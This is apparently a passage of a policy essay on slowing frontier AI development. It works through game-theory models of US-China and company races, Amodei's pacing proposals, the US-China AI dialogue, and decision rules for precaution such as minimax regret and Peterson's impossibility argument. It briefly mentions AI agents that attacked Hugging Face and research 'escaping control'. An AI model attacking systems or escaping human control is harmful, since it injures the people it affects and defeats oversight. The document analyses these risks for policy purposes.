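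America's lead over China in AI models is much smaller than its lead in chips. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November 2026 that the leading American companies' models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. This is one executive's estimate, and a small lead helps justify the tighter limits he wants on chip sales to China.

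If Amodei is right and China keeps its present speed, the United States could halt for six to twelve months before China caught up. If it slowed to half speed instead, China would take one to two years to catch up, but US progress would still be delayed by only six to twelve months, so there would be no more extra time for safety research than under a halt. Amodei thinks "an extra year or two" before AI becomes critically powerful could greatly reduce the danger. The longest lead he describes, twelve months, would be just long enough for the shorter of those delays.

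The lead could be longer or shorter than calculated. Followers often copy leaders. American officials and companies accuse Chinese firms of *distillation*, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers without permission. A follower that relies on this has less to copy when the leader slows down, which would make the lead last longer. But the lead would disappear immediately if someone stole the leader's newest model.

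Months are also a poor measure of a state's lead when AI research is speeding up. If each generation of AI helps to build the next, a system six months ahead may be slightly better this year and vastly better in three years. A pause of the same length would then give up a much larger advantage if it came later.

### A model in which states choose to pause

Economists and philosophers use game theory, the study of choices whose outcomes depend on what others choose, to work out whether two rivals would slow down. Three recent models give quite different results.

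*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states, a leader and a laggard, that each choose once between racing and pausing. There is a 15% chance of catastrophe if the state that builds superintelligence first was racing, and no chance if it was pausing. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gets a payoff of 1. The loser gets 0 if the winner takes everything, and more if the loser gets a share of the benefits. A catastrophe does the same amount of harm, *C*, to each state.

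Racing makes a state more likely to win. In the version of the model where skill matters much more than luck, a state that races against an evenly matched rival that doesn't race wins about 82% of the time. Whether this advantage tempts a state to race depends on *C*. The table applies the model's formulas to two evenly matched states.

| Situation | Both will pause if each trusts the other to, when *C* is above | Each pauses even if the other races, when *C* is above |
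|---|---|---|
| The winner takes everything and luck matters little | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| The winner takes everything and luck matters more | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| The loser keeps 30% of the prize and luck matters little | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, both states race if a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If it is more than 8.9 times as bad, both pause even without an agreement. In between, each state prefers to do whatever the other does, so the result depends on trust. When luck matters more, a head start counts for less and pausing becomes easier.

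The model also covers the case that worries American officials, in which a leader pauses and a laggard doesn't. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice, and *C* is 2. The laggard then races whatever the leader does, because racing is its only real chance of winning. The leader still does better by pausing. This lowers its chance of winning from 88% to 62% but cuts the chance of catastrophe from 15% to about 6%, because only a win by the laggard would be dangerous.

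This is a real answer to step 5 of the argument from rivalry, but the model defines a pause generously. A state that pauses can still win the race, and its system is then perfectly safe. That describes slow and careful development better than the moratorium the authors want to defend. The model also ends when one state wins, although the loser might still build a dangerous system. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which organized the Statement on Superintelligence, and the paper has not yet gone through peer review.

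### A model in which the size of the catastrophe doesn't matter

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, is much gloomier. Two states have almost finished building artificial general intelligence, and each has to decide whether to launch first or let the other do so. The system is worth *V* to whoever launches it, launching costs *I*, and the system turns out to be safe with probability *π*. If it isn't safe, both states suffer ruin at a cost of *D*. The loser gets nothing from a safe system. The expected payoffs are

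launching first: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

letting the rival launch: −(1 − *π*)*D*

The term for ruin is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares them. The state launches first whenever *πV* is greater than *I*, however terrible ruin would be.

Suppose the system has an 80% chance of being safe, is worth 10 if safe and costs 1 to launch, and ruin would mean a loss of 100. Launching first is worth 8 − 20 − 1 = −13 and letting the rival launch is worth −20, so the state launches, even though it expects to be worse off than if nobody had. If ruin would mean a loss of 1,000 instead, the payoffs are −193 and −200, and the state still launches. Tan calls the range of cases in which states launch at an expected loss the "suicide region", which grows as the loss from ruin increases.

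Nuclear weapons work differently, as Tan points out. A state that doesn't strike first can expect to survive if its rival also holds back, so the more destructive a war would be, the more reason both sides have to hold back.

A state that considers itself more careful than its rival has even more reason to launch. Suppose the rival's system has a 70% chance of being safe. Letting the rival launch then means an expected loss of 30. Launching first means an expected loss of 21 even if the state's own system is worthless, so the state launches anyway to stop the rival from launching a more dangerous one. Tan calls this motive the "saviour premium". It grows with the fear of ruin, so the people most afraid of AI could have the strongest reason to build it quickly.

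The model's weakness is that its second payoff assumes the rival will launch. If both states held back, each would get 0, which is better than −13 or −20. Tan acknowledges that the model describes a race already under way, where the rival accelerates by default. If one state's restraint made the other's more likely, the risk of ruin would no longer cancel out of the comparison.

Sharing the prize would also help. In the first example, the loser would have to receive about 49% of it for the states to wait as long as a planner acting for both would want. Tan also considers making the state that launches an uncertified system forfeit a deposit of twice the cost of ruin, but admits that nobody could afford the deposit.

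### A model in which rivals watch each other

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two rival companies that can speed up or slow down their AI development at any time. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Each company earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's does. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and once the more capable company's AI gets ahead of that research, both companies face a risk of disaster that would end their profits forever.

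Suppose a year of development at full speed raises a company's profits by about 20% and lowers its rival's by about 10%, and that safety research moves half as fast. The companies can race, or they can *pace* themselves by going only as fast as safety research. If both race, their profits grow about 5 percentage points a year faster than if both pace themselves. A company that paces itself while its rival races gives up about 10 points of growth a year. If the risk of disaster doesn't change as AI gets further ahead of safety research, there are three possibilities.

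- If the risk is below 5% a year, the companies race.
- Between 5% and 10%, they may do either, depending on what each expects of the other.
- Above 10%, racing is no longer stable, because a company would gain by slowing down even against a rival that didn't.

In this model, greater danger does make companies more careful, because each can slow down, see whether the other does the same, and speed up again if it doesn't. The threat of returning to a race helps keep both from abandoning the slowdown.

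Secrecy weakens the threat, because a rival that races undetected for a year gains half a year's progress. If the annual risk is 5.5% and companies discount future profits by 15% a year, pacing works only if progress stays hidden for no more than about a year. Outside evaluators working at the companies could shorten that delay. Pacing also has to start early enough, since a leader whose AI is already far ahead of safety research may lose too much by waiting for the research to catch up.

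The three models give different results because they rest on different assumptions about what one side's restraint achieves. In Tan's model, it achieves nothing, since the rival launches anyway. In Roussel and colleagues' model, it makes the world safer whenever the careful state still wins. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, it can also persuade the rival to slow down. Tan's assumption fits the last weeks of a race better than the years before, so an agreement should be easier to reach while neither side is about to finish.

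Tan predicts that disasters short of extinction won't slow the race, because the prize for winning remains. The response to the attack on Hugging Face partly tests this prediction. OpenAI paused some of its training afterwards, and Amodei gave two reasons for wanting a slowdown: the attack, and the fact that AI had begun to help build its successors. Companies therefore responded more than Tan's model would suggest, at least for a while, but governments have not yet slowed AI development.

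### What AI companies have tried

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to Fudenberg and Koh, they urged the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools that pacing would need. That is a smaller request than a slowdown, since the tools would only make one possible.

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing three steps that need not come strictly in order. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they could check what it was doing. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would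 try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

He argued that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when AI systems were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones. He now considers the current models a "gold mine" of such insight. This matters to the argument from rivalry because giving up part of a lead is worthwhile only if researchers can use the extra time well.

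Amodei accepts that the lead over China limits how far democratic countries can slow down by themselves. According to Kumari, he ranks possible agreements with China by difficulty. A ban on certain dangerous uses of AI would be relatively easy. Tests for acute risks, a global standards body and a speed limit on self-improving AI would be harder. A broad limit on AI progress would be hardest, because the incentive to cheat could be enormous. He wants any agreement to have strong verification, or to be narrow enough that cheating would not bring a decisive military advantage.

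He also wants to lengthen the lead through measures such as stopping sales of advanced chips to China, preventing smuggling and protecting models from theft. He believes these could widen the gap over the next three to five years. But according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, China could respond by restricting rare earths, which American manufacturers need for missiles and drones, and American data centers depend on many Chinese components.

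In Roussel and colleagues' model, a larger lead makes the leader more willing to pause and the laggard less willing, because a laggard that pauses is almost certain to lose. Chip controls could therefore give the United States more time to slow down alone while making a joint slowdown harder to negotiate.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November), Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. He said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely. But he also asked for a legal speed limit. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help develop the next one, except in safety work, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Regulators could also block models that passed certain levels of ability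 without matching improvements in safety.

If American companies produced three such models a year and all research stopped during each wait, the waits would total six to nine months a year, enough to use up most or all of the lead. The actual delay would be shorter because people and older models could keep working. It would be longer the more the newest model contributes to research, and that contribution will grow as AI systems do more of the work.

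Anthropic has adopted a weaker version for itself, with a 14-day wait, and has also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presents the company's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. He calls six weeks "very substantial", since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay hardly affects the national lead, because Anthropic's competitors can continue. Google had released four new models since the middle of October.

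Critics attacked the proposals from opposite sides. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objected that Amodei had not said how to control the officials who would enforce the limits, and that the rules would protect the largest companies. Representative Greg Casar wanted much stricter rules. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that he and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

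Amodei hopes competitors will copy the safety practices of a company that is both careful and successful, and he denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he admits that staying ahead also speeds up the field. thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* replies that this is a bad trade if even the best company's safety is inadequate. Amodei also concedes that the strategy partly works for a company that isn't in first place, which weakens the case for trying to lead.

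### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

President Trump rejected the September proposal, saying that "whoever wins AI wins" and that the United States must not lose its lead. Yet his government was already discussing the dangers with China. Later that month, the two countries agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

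In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue had begun. According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), the two governments are setting up a direct channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents. They also expect to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Better tests in China would make a Chinese company less likely to lose control of a system, so this part of the dialogue addresses the second harm even if the race continues.

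Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement included this. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a broader account from China's state news agency, in which Xi called for the two countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control". Bessent also said that the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips.

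None of this limits the speed of AI research. Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence. A conditional restriction needs two willing governments and a way for each to check on the other, and at the end of November neither condition was met. A channel for reporting incidents could help build trust, but it can't prove that a government has stopped the restricted work if that government chooses what to report.

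### How slowing down can make things worse

The best argument against slowing down is that, even if AI could cause a catastrophe, a careful country may reduce the risk it creates and still increase the risk to the world. The figures below are invented, and are based on the assumptions that only the first country to build superintelligence matters and that the rival takes the same risks whatever the careful country does.

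| Policy of the careful country | Chance that it finishes first | Its own risk of catastrophe | Rival's risk | Total risk | Chance that the rival wins and keeps control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 90% | 10% | 20% | 11% | 8% |
| Short slowdown | 85% | 7% | 20% | 9% | 12% |
| Long slowdown | 60% | 5% | 20% | 11% | 32% |
| Near halt | 20% | 2% | 20% | 16% | 64% |

The long slowdown halves the careful country's own risk, but the total risk stays at 11% because the careless rival is now more likely to finish first. The rival is also four times as likely to control superintelligence. The near halt makes both dangers worse. Anyone who supports a long restriction by one country has to explain which of these figures is wrong.

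The short slowdown has a lower total risk than full speed or the long slowdown, because it uses only part of the careful country's lead. But it raises the chance that the rival wins and keeps control, from 8% at full speed to 12%, so someone who fears domination nearly as much as extinction might still prefer full speed. If the rival joined the long slowdown and halved its own risk too, the careful country would again finish first 90% of the time, and the total risk would be 5.5%, half the risk at full speed.

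Most of the case depends on assuming that the leader is twice as careful as its rival. If both ran a 20% risk, the total risk would be 20% whoever finished first, and the only reason to hurry would be fear of domination. American companies can't just assume they are more careful, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were American.

Opponents of slowing down can also argue that the country should save its lead for a pause just before the most dangerous step, much as Bostrom advises developers to do. But even if somebody recognized that step in time, each company's closest domestic competitors would be only a few months behind. They would overtake a company that paused alone long before the country lost its lead. To use the national lead for safety, the government would have to make all the leading companies slow down together, and it would need the legal power to do so before they reached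 the dangerous step.

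## Which decision rules still choose when every option could end in catastrophe?

When a rival might cause a catastrophe whatever a government does, maximin can't choose between the government's policies, but some other rules can. The table below uses fictional payoffs to show how they work.

| Policy | S1: research stays controllable, rival refuses restraint | S2: research escapes control at full speed, rival would match restraint | S3: research escapes control, rival continues regardless |
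|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 100 | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| Restrict alone | −200 | 80 | −1,000 |
| Conditional restriction | 90 | 80 | −1,000 |

In S1, restricting alone gives the rival the lead, which is valued at −200. A conditional restriction never takes effect there because the rival doesn't adopt it, so the government loses only 10 points on the negotiations. Either restriction prevents the catastrophe in S2, but nothing the government does can prevent it in S3.

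### What each rule chooses

Maximin ties all three policies at −1,000.

*Leximin* breaks such a tie by comparing the second-worst outcomes, then the third-worst, and so on. The second-worst outcome is −1,000 for continuing, −200 for restricting alone and 80 for a conditional restriction, so leximin chooses the conditional restriction.

*Minimax regret* chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest. A policy's regret in a given state is the best payoff available in that state minus the policy's own payoff. In S2 the best payoff is 80, so the regret from continuing is 80 − (−1,000) = 1,080.

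| Policy | Regret in S1 | Regret in S2 | Regret in S3 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0 | 1,080 | 0 | 1,080 |
| Restrict alone | 300 | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| Conditional restriction | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Minimax regret also chooses the conditional restriction. S3 doesn't affect the decision, because catastrophe is unavoidable there and no option adds regret. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this rule needs more than a ranking of the outcomes, because regret depends on how much better one outcome is than another.

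Expected utility also needs probabilities. Let *p* be the chance that the research escapes control at full speed, and *q* the chance that, if it does, the rival would match a restriction. Then S1 has a probability of 1 − *p*, S2 of *pq*, and S3 of *p*(1 − *q*). Compared with continuing, restricting alone loses 300 in S1, gains 1,080 in S2 and makes no difference in S3. It is therefore better when 1,080*pq* is greater than 300(1 − *p*), which means

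*p* > 300 / (300 + 1,080*q*)

Restricting alone never beats continuing if the rival would never match the restriction (*q* = 0), because *p* would have to be above 100%. Restricting alone beats continuing when *p* is above about 36% if *q* is 0.5, and above about 22% if *q* is 1. Giving worse outcomes Buchak's extra weight, with the same squaring as in the music student example, lowers the threshold at *q* = 0.5 from 36% to about 25%.

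A conditional restriction becomes better than continuing at a much lower risk, just under 2% when *q* is 0.5. It is also at least as good as restricting alone in every state, so a government that could get one would never need to restrict alone. This is largely because the table assigns only a small loss to negotiating and assumes that cheating is impossible.

Maximin and minimax regret can also disagree about which option is precautionary. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson imagines a lake that is dying for unknown reasons. Adding iron acetate might save it, but would harm animals that drink the water. He assigns a value of −12 to the death of the lake and −5 to the harm to the animals.

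| | Iron saves the lake | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Maximin selects doing nothing, because its worst outcome is −12, compared with −17 for adding the iron. Minimax regret selects adding the iron, because its largest regret is 5, compared with 7 for doing nothing. Hansson thinks doing nothing is the precautionary choice, since it avoids the worst outcome. Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret because it also takes into account the benefits people give up.

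Chisholm and Clarke have the better case. Maximin rejects the iron treatment because it might fail and leave people with a dead lake and sick animals too. The same reasoning counts against any precaution that has drawbacks and might not work. If the 10 points lost to negotiations still mattered after a catastrophe, a conditional restriction would be worth −1,010 in S3. Maximin and leximin would then reject the restriction because of those 10 points, even though its largest regret would still be 10. The AI table avoids this problem by treating a catastrophe as equally bad regardless of any points lost beforehand, which is reasonable if nobody survives.

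### If the rival's lead is itself a catastrophe

Suppose officials think that a rival's lead would be as bad as losing control of AI, and lower the value they assign to that lead from −200 to −1,000. Every rule that yields a choice still ranks a conditional restriction above restricting alone. But if the rival won't negotiate, the government has to choose between continuing and restricting alone, and two of the rules give a different answer than they did at −200.

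Leximin now selects continuing. Both policies have two outcomes of −1,000, so leximin compares their third outcomes, which are 100 for continuing and 80 for restricting alone. Minimax regret also selects continuing, because the largest regret from restricting alone has risen from 300 to 1,100, compared with 1,080 from continuing. Under expected utility, the risk needed to justify restricting alone rises from about 36% to about 67% when *q* is 0.5.

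The recommendations of leximin and minimax regret reverse here because of a difference of only 20 points. If successful restraint in S2 were worth 101 instead of 80, both rules would again recommend restricting alone, while the expected-utility threshold would still be about 67%. Nobody could estimate the value of a world with slower AI to within 20 points on a scale where extinction is −1,000, so a minister shouldn't put much trust in either reversal.

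Another weakness of leximin is that its answer can depend on how officials divide up the states. Suppose they split S2 in two, depending on whether the research escapes control this year or next. Continuing then has three outcomes of −1,000 and restricting alone has two, so leximin selects restriction, although the danger hasn't changed. Minimax regret gives the same answer however finely officials divide S2.

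But adding an option that nobody should take can change which option minimax regret selects. Suppose an adviser proposes merging the country's AI program with the rival's. The merger would be worth 150 in S2 and −1,000 in S3, but −1,200 in S1, where the rival would steal the shared secrets and become even harder to resist. Its largest regret is 1,300, so minimax regret rejects it. However, the proposal raises the best payoff in S2 to 150, which makes the largest regret for continuing 1,150. The rule now selects restricting alone, whose largest regret is 1,100. If the adviser withdrew the proposal, the rule would select continuing again. This violates a standard consistency condition that Stewart calls property α, which requires an acceptable option to stay acceptable when other options are removed.

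### If the rival can cheat

There could also be a fourth state, S4, in which the research is controllable but the rival signs the agreement and cheats undetected. If the rival's lead is again valued at −200, continuing is worth 100 in S4 and either restriction is worth −200.

The largest regret from a conditional restriction rises from 10 to 300, the same as for restricting alone. Leximin still chooses the conditional restriction. But if the rival's lead is worth −1,000, leximin and minimax regret both rank continuing above either restriction. These two rules therefore don't support even a conditional restriction for a government that considers domination as bad as extinction and takes undetected cheating seriously.

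Expected utility accounts for how likely the cheating is. Suppose the probabilities of S1 to S4 are 60%, 10%, 10% and 20%. Continuing has an expected utility of −120, compared with −78 for a conditional restriction if the rival's lead is valued at −200, or −238 if the lead is valued at −1,000. If better inspections reduced the probability of S4 to 2% and raised that of S1 to 78%, the restriction's expected utility would be about −42 even with the lead valued at −1,000.

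Better inspections make no difference under minimax regret unless they rule out undetected cheating entirely. Otherwise, the largest regret from the agreement stays at 1,100, whether inspectors catch 99% of violations or none. This is a serious fault in a rule for deciding about arms control or AI.

### Peterson's impossibility argument

Expected utility has a different drawback for supporters of precaution, because it can let ordinary benefits outweigh a higher risk of catastrophe. If *p* is 10% and *q* is 0.5 in the original table, restricting alone would cut the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 5%, but expected utility still favours continuing. Many people would like a rule that forbids this, but Peterson (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, argues that no such rule can satisfy the other requirements of rational choice.

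Peterson gives two proofs. One concerns a rule that favors whichever option is less likely to have a "fatal" outcome, meaning one beyond some level of harm, and ranks options equally if their chances of a fatal outcome are the same. Suppose option A has a 2% chance of killing a tenth of humanity and a 1% chance of killing everyone, while option B has a 1% chance of killing a tenth and a 2% chance of killing everyone. Both have a 3% chance of a fatal outcome, so the rule treats them as equally good. But it is reasonable to require that an option get better when a worse outcome becomes less likely and a milder one becomes more likely by the same amount. Peterson calls this requirement *covariance*, and it makes A better than B.

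This proof is correct, but a defender can avoid its conclusion by denying that options with the same chance of a fatal outcome are always equally good. The conclusion of Peterson's other proof is harder to avoid. That proof uses four conditions, which Boyer-Kassem sets out as follows.

1. *Precaution.* If one option is sufficiently more likely than another to have a fatal outcome, choose the other. This applies only when the two fatal outcomes are equally bad and neither is negligibly unlikely.
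2. *The Archimedean condition.* If an option's ordinary outcomes get worse, some real reduction in its chance of a fatal outcome exactly makes up for this.
3. *Dominance.* If one option does at least as well as another in every state, nobody should prefer the other.
4. *Total order.* People can rank all the options, and the ranking is consistent. If A is better than B, B isn't better than A, and if B is also better than C, then A is better than C.

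The conflict is between the first two conditions. Suppose one policy has a 10% chance of catastrophe, and a second is the same except that its economic benefits are smaller. Under the Archimedean condition, lowering the second policy's chance of catastrophe to some level, say 8%, would make it exactly as good as the first. But if that 2-point reduction is large enough to trigger the precaution condition, the second policy is better than the first, so the two can't be equally good.

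One of Boyer-Kassem's three objections is that Peterson's proof doesn't cover cases where nobody can list the possible outcomes, because it compares the outcomes of different options. Before scientists linked mad cow disease to a fatal brain disease in people, for instance, nobody would have listed that outcome. In *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, Peterson (2017) replied that his proof assumes nothing about what people know, only that they could rank the outcomes if they learned more. Boyer-Kassem (2017) largely accepted this in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent*, except where values can't be compared even in principle.

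Another objection is that the precaution condition, as worded, covers only the most likely fatal outcome of each option. Boyer-Kassem imagines a leaking nuclear plant that can be repaired in two ways. The first repair has a 20% chance of killing the team in a single kind of accident. The second could kill them in any of five kinds of accident, each with a 10% chance, and only one kind can happen. Under Peterson's condition, the second repair is preferable because 10% is less than 20%, even though its total chance of killing the team is 50%. Peterson replied that the problem is better described by merging the five accidents into one state. But Boyer-Kassem points out that Peterson doesn't explain why that description is better, or what to do when the accidents differ.

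Boyer-Kassem's most important objection is that the Archimedean condition assumes what supporters of precaution deny. To treat an outcome as fatal is to hold that ordinary benefits can't make up for a higher chance of it. Peterson accepted that the intuition behind the condition "is at odds with the precautionary principle." Boyer-Kassem concludes that the theorem shows where precaution departs from cost-benefit analysis without showing that precaution is wrong, and a person can reject trade-offs with catastrophe without contradicting herself.

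### How much would a defender have to reject?

Boyer-Kassem also suspected that nobody could extend Peterson's proof to values that can't be compared. Stewart extends it by asking only which options are acceptable when people choose from a given list, instead of ranking them. Two options can both be acceptable without being equally good, for example when one saves lives, the other protects liberty, and nobody knows how to weigh the two. He also allows cases where people can't say which of two events is more likely.

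His version of the proof drops dominance and total order, and replaces the Archimedean condition with a very weak one. The new condition requires only that, in at least one pair of options with the same possible outcomes, the option sufficiently more likely to end in catastrophe is acceptable. Under the precaution condition, such an option is never acceptable, so the two conditions conflict directly.

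This is close to stating a contradiction outright, but it shows that a supporter of strict precaution has to deny that any benefit, in any situation, could justify a sufficiently higher chance of catastrophe. Saying that lives and money are incommensurable isn't enough to escape Peterson's argument. Stewart's wording compares each option's total chance of the fatal outcome, so it also removes the problem of the leaking plant, though he doesn't present it as a reply.

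Supporters of precaution who allow some trade-offs face other difficulties. Stefánsson argues in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (2019) that combining a precautionary rule with a weak trade-off condition leads either to inconsistent rankings or to advice that depends on whether people judge their choices separately or together. The example of the 20 AI generations showed how the second problem can arise.

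### Should avoiding catastrophe always come first?

Steel and Bartha (2023), in *Trade-offs and the precautionary principle*, use a rule that openly gives up the Archimedean condition. Under this rule, people first choose the option with the lowest chance of catastrophe. If several options tie, they choose the one among them with the highest expected utility in ordinary costs and benefits. Economists and philosophers call such a rule *lexicographic* because it works like alphabetical order in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only when the first letters are the same.

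In the original table, the chance of catastrophe is *p* if the government continues and *p*(1 − *q*) under either restriction. Continuing is therefore ruled out if there is any chance that the rival would match a restriction. The two restrictions tie at the first stage, and the conditional one is chosen at the second because it loses less in S1.

The rule is very demanding if the government can only restrict alone. If *p* and *q* are both 1%, restricting alone would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 1% to 0.99% and would almost certainly give the rival the lead. The rule still requires the restriction, as it would if the lead were worth −900.

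But if the rival's lead also counts as a catastrophe, the government should restrict alone only when *p* is greater than 1/(1 + *q*). At *q* = 0.5 the threshold is about 67%, almost the same as under expected utility. So the rule stops favouring restriction once both dangers count at the first stage, and officials again need to estimate probabilities.

Steel and Bartha designed their version partly to answer the complaint that precaution can't guide spending on several possible catastrophes. If the catastrophes are equally bad and could happen more than once, their rule is to minimise the expected number. If the catastrophes are *terminal*, meaning that nothing afterwards makes any difference, the rule is to minimise the chance that one happens. Suppose a government faces independent risks of 10% and 20%, and can either eliminate the smaller one or halve the larger one. The expected number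 of catastrophes is 0.2 either way, but the chance of at least one is 20% if the government eliminates the smaller risk and 19% if it halves the larger one. It should therefore halve the larger one if the catastrophes are terminal. Extinction is terminal, but domination by a rival may not be, because the rival could still lose control of its AI later.

Stefánsson (2024), in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, finds it very hard to believe that no benefit could outweigh any chance of a catastrophe. He also objects to the sharp line between catastrophes and other harms. For example, a government might be deciding whether to impose a lockdown. Its experts agree that without one, the number of extra patients in intensive care will stay just below the number the government considers catastrophic, so it decides that the economic benefits of staying open are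 worth the risk. Then the least reliable expert arrives late and predicts one more patient, which would reach the catastrophic number. Under the lexical model, if there is any chance that he is right, no economic benefit can now justify staying open.

Making the threshold for catastrophe vague doesn't solve the problem. Suppose 1,000 patients is clearly not a catastrophe, 2,000 clearly is, and 1,500 is a borderline case. If officials weigh costs and benefits in borderline cases, they might prefer a policy with 1,500 patients and a stronger economy to one with 1,000, and a policy with 2,000 patients and an even stronger economy to the one with 1,500. But they would also prefer 1,000 patients to 2,000, because only the second is clearly catastrophic, so their preferences are circular. If they rule out any policy when they prefer another, they can't choose any of the three.

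Stefánsson accepts that extinction may be different, since humanity either survives or doesn't. His objection is therefore weaker against a rule that applies only to extinction than against one whose first stage includes domination by a rival, which comes in degrees. He also concedes that the two-stage rule may do well in practice when probabilities are too uncertain for exact calculations.

Somebody also has to decide what belongs at the first stage. Boyer-Kassem and Duchene (2023) suggest that it could include ethical catastrophes. They discuss blood services that have excluded men who have sex with men because HIV is more common in this group, and ask whether precaution is being used to justify discrimination. Similarly, someone who fears that enforcing a halt to AI research would require mass surveillance could count that surveillance as a catastrophe. The rule would then give the chance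 of mass surveillance the same weight as the chance of extinction.

Stewart explores the opposite order, with trade-offs first and caution second. Officials start with a range of probabilities they consider reasonable and discard any option that doesn't have the highest expected utility under at least one of them. They then choose the remaining option whose lowest expected utility across that range is highest. This second step is called *Γ-maximin* (gamma-maximin), which is the same as ordinary maximin when officials can't exclude any probabilities.

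Suppose the government has to choose between continuing and restricting alone in the original table, and *q* is 0.5. If *p* is between 10% and 30%, continuing has the higher expected utility throughout, so Stewart's rule chooses it. Steel and Bartha's rule would choose restricting alone because it halves the chance of catastrophe. If *p* could be as high as 50%, each policy is best somewhere in the range. At worst, continuing is worth −450 and restricting alone −330, so Stewart's rule chooses restricting alone too.

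Stewart's order seems more sensible for a government that might have to give up a great deal for a tiny reduction in risk. But the result depends on the upper end of the range, which people who disagree about AI would set very differently. Strong supporters of precaution might also object, as Stewart acknowledges, that a government following his rule would discard cautious options before considering how cautious they are.

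### States that nobody has listed

All these rules start from a list of states, but some of the most important dangers may not be on it. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, give an example from economics. Two researchers modelled how the Federal Reserve learned about inflation from 1960 onwards by comparing three theories of the economy. Economists hadn't yet developed two of the three in 1960, so the researchers gave each of those a starting probability of 1%, although no central banker could have listed them at the time.

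Dominitz and Manski add a *residual state* to cover everything nobody has listed. They also give each state a *degree of membership* between 0 and 1 for how fully it belongs on the list. Unlike probabilities, these degrees don't have to add up to 1, so officials can take one state more seriously without taking the others less seriously.

Dominitz and Manski then multiply the payoffs by the degrees of membership. For a finite list, adding up the weighted payoffs gives the same choice as expected utility with suitable probabilities. Weighting changes minimax regret more substantially. With the rival's lead worth −1,000, a conditional restriction had a largest regret of 1,100 because cheating might go undetected, compared with 1,080 for continuing. If S4 has a degree of membership of 0.5 and the other states have 1, the restriction's weighted regret is 550, and minimax regret chooses it. Better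 inspections could lower that degree further, which answers the objection that they make no difference under minimax regret.

Weighted maximin works badly. If all the payoffs are positive, an impossible state has a weighted payoff of 0 under every option, so all the options tie. Raising a state's weight can also make the rule switch away from the option that is best in that state. Suppose option A is worth 10 in one state and 5 in another, while B is worth 8 and 7. If the first state has a weight of 0.2 and the second a weight of 1, A's lowest weighted payoff is 2 and B's is 1.6, so the rule chooses A. If the first state's weight rises to 1, the lowest payoffs are 5 and 7, so the rule chooses B, although A is better in the first state. Dominitz and Manski are right that the rule has this fault, but they illustrate it with negative payoffs, where it can't occur.

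Dominitz and Manski have officials set limits on how much better or worse one option could be than another in the residual state, which covers the possibilities not listed, so nobody has to know the payoffs there. They use this to interpret the precautionary principle, drawing on Simon Grant and John Quiggin, who apply the principle to choices between a well-understood option and one that might bring unpleasant surprises. If the surprises could be bad enough and the residual state has enough weight, the well-understood option ranks higher even if it looks worse in every calculation based on the listed states.

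Suppose the rival's lead is worth −1,000 and no agreement is possible, so minimax regret narrowly favours continuing over restricting alone. Officials then add a residual state with a degree of membership of 0.6, in which continuing could be up to 2,000 points worse than restricting. The largest weighted regret from continuing rises to 1,200, above the 1,100 from restricting alone, so the government should restrict.

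This works only if restriction brings fewer unpleasant surprises than continuing. If restriction could also turn out up to 2,000 points worse than continuing, both policies have a largest regret of 1,200 and the rule can't choose. The assumption is often reasonable for a new pesticide, because farmers already know what life without it is like. But nobody has experienced a halt in one country while a rival automates its AI research, either. A joint halt would be more familiar, at least in the early years, because people already know how to live with the AI systems they have.

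Officials would still have to choose the degree of membership of a state they can't describe, and Dominitz and Manski admit this may be hard. They plan to study whether real decision-makers can state such degrees and find them useful.
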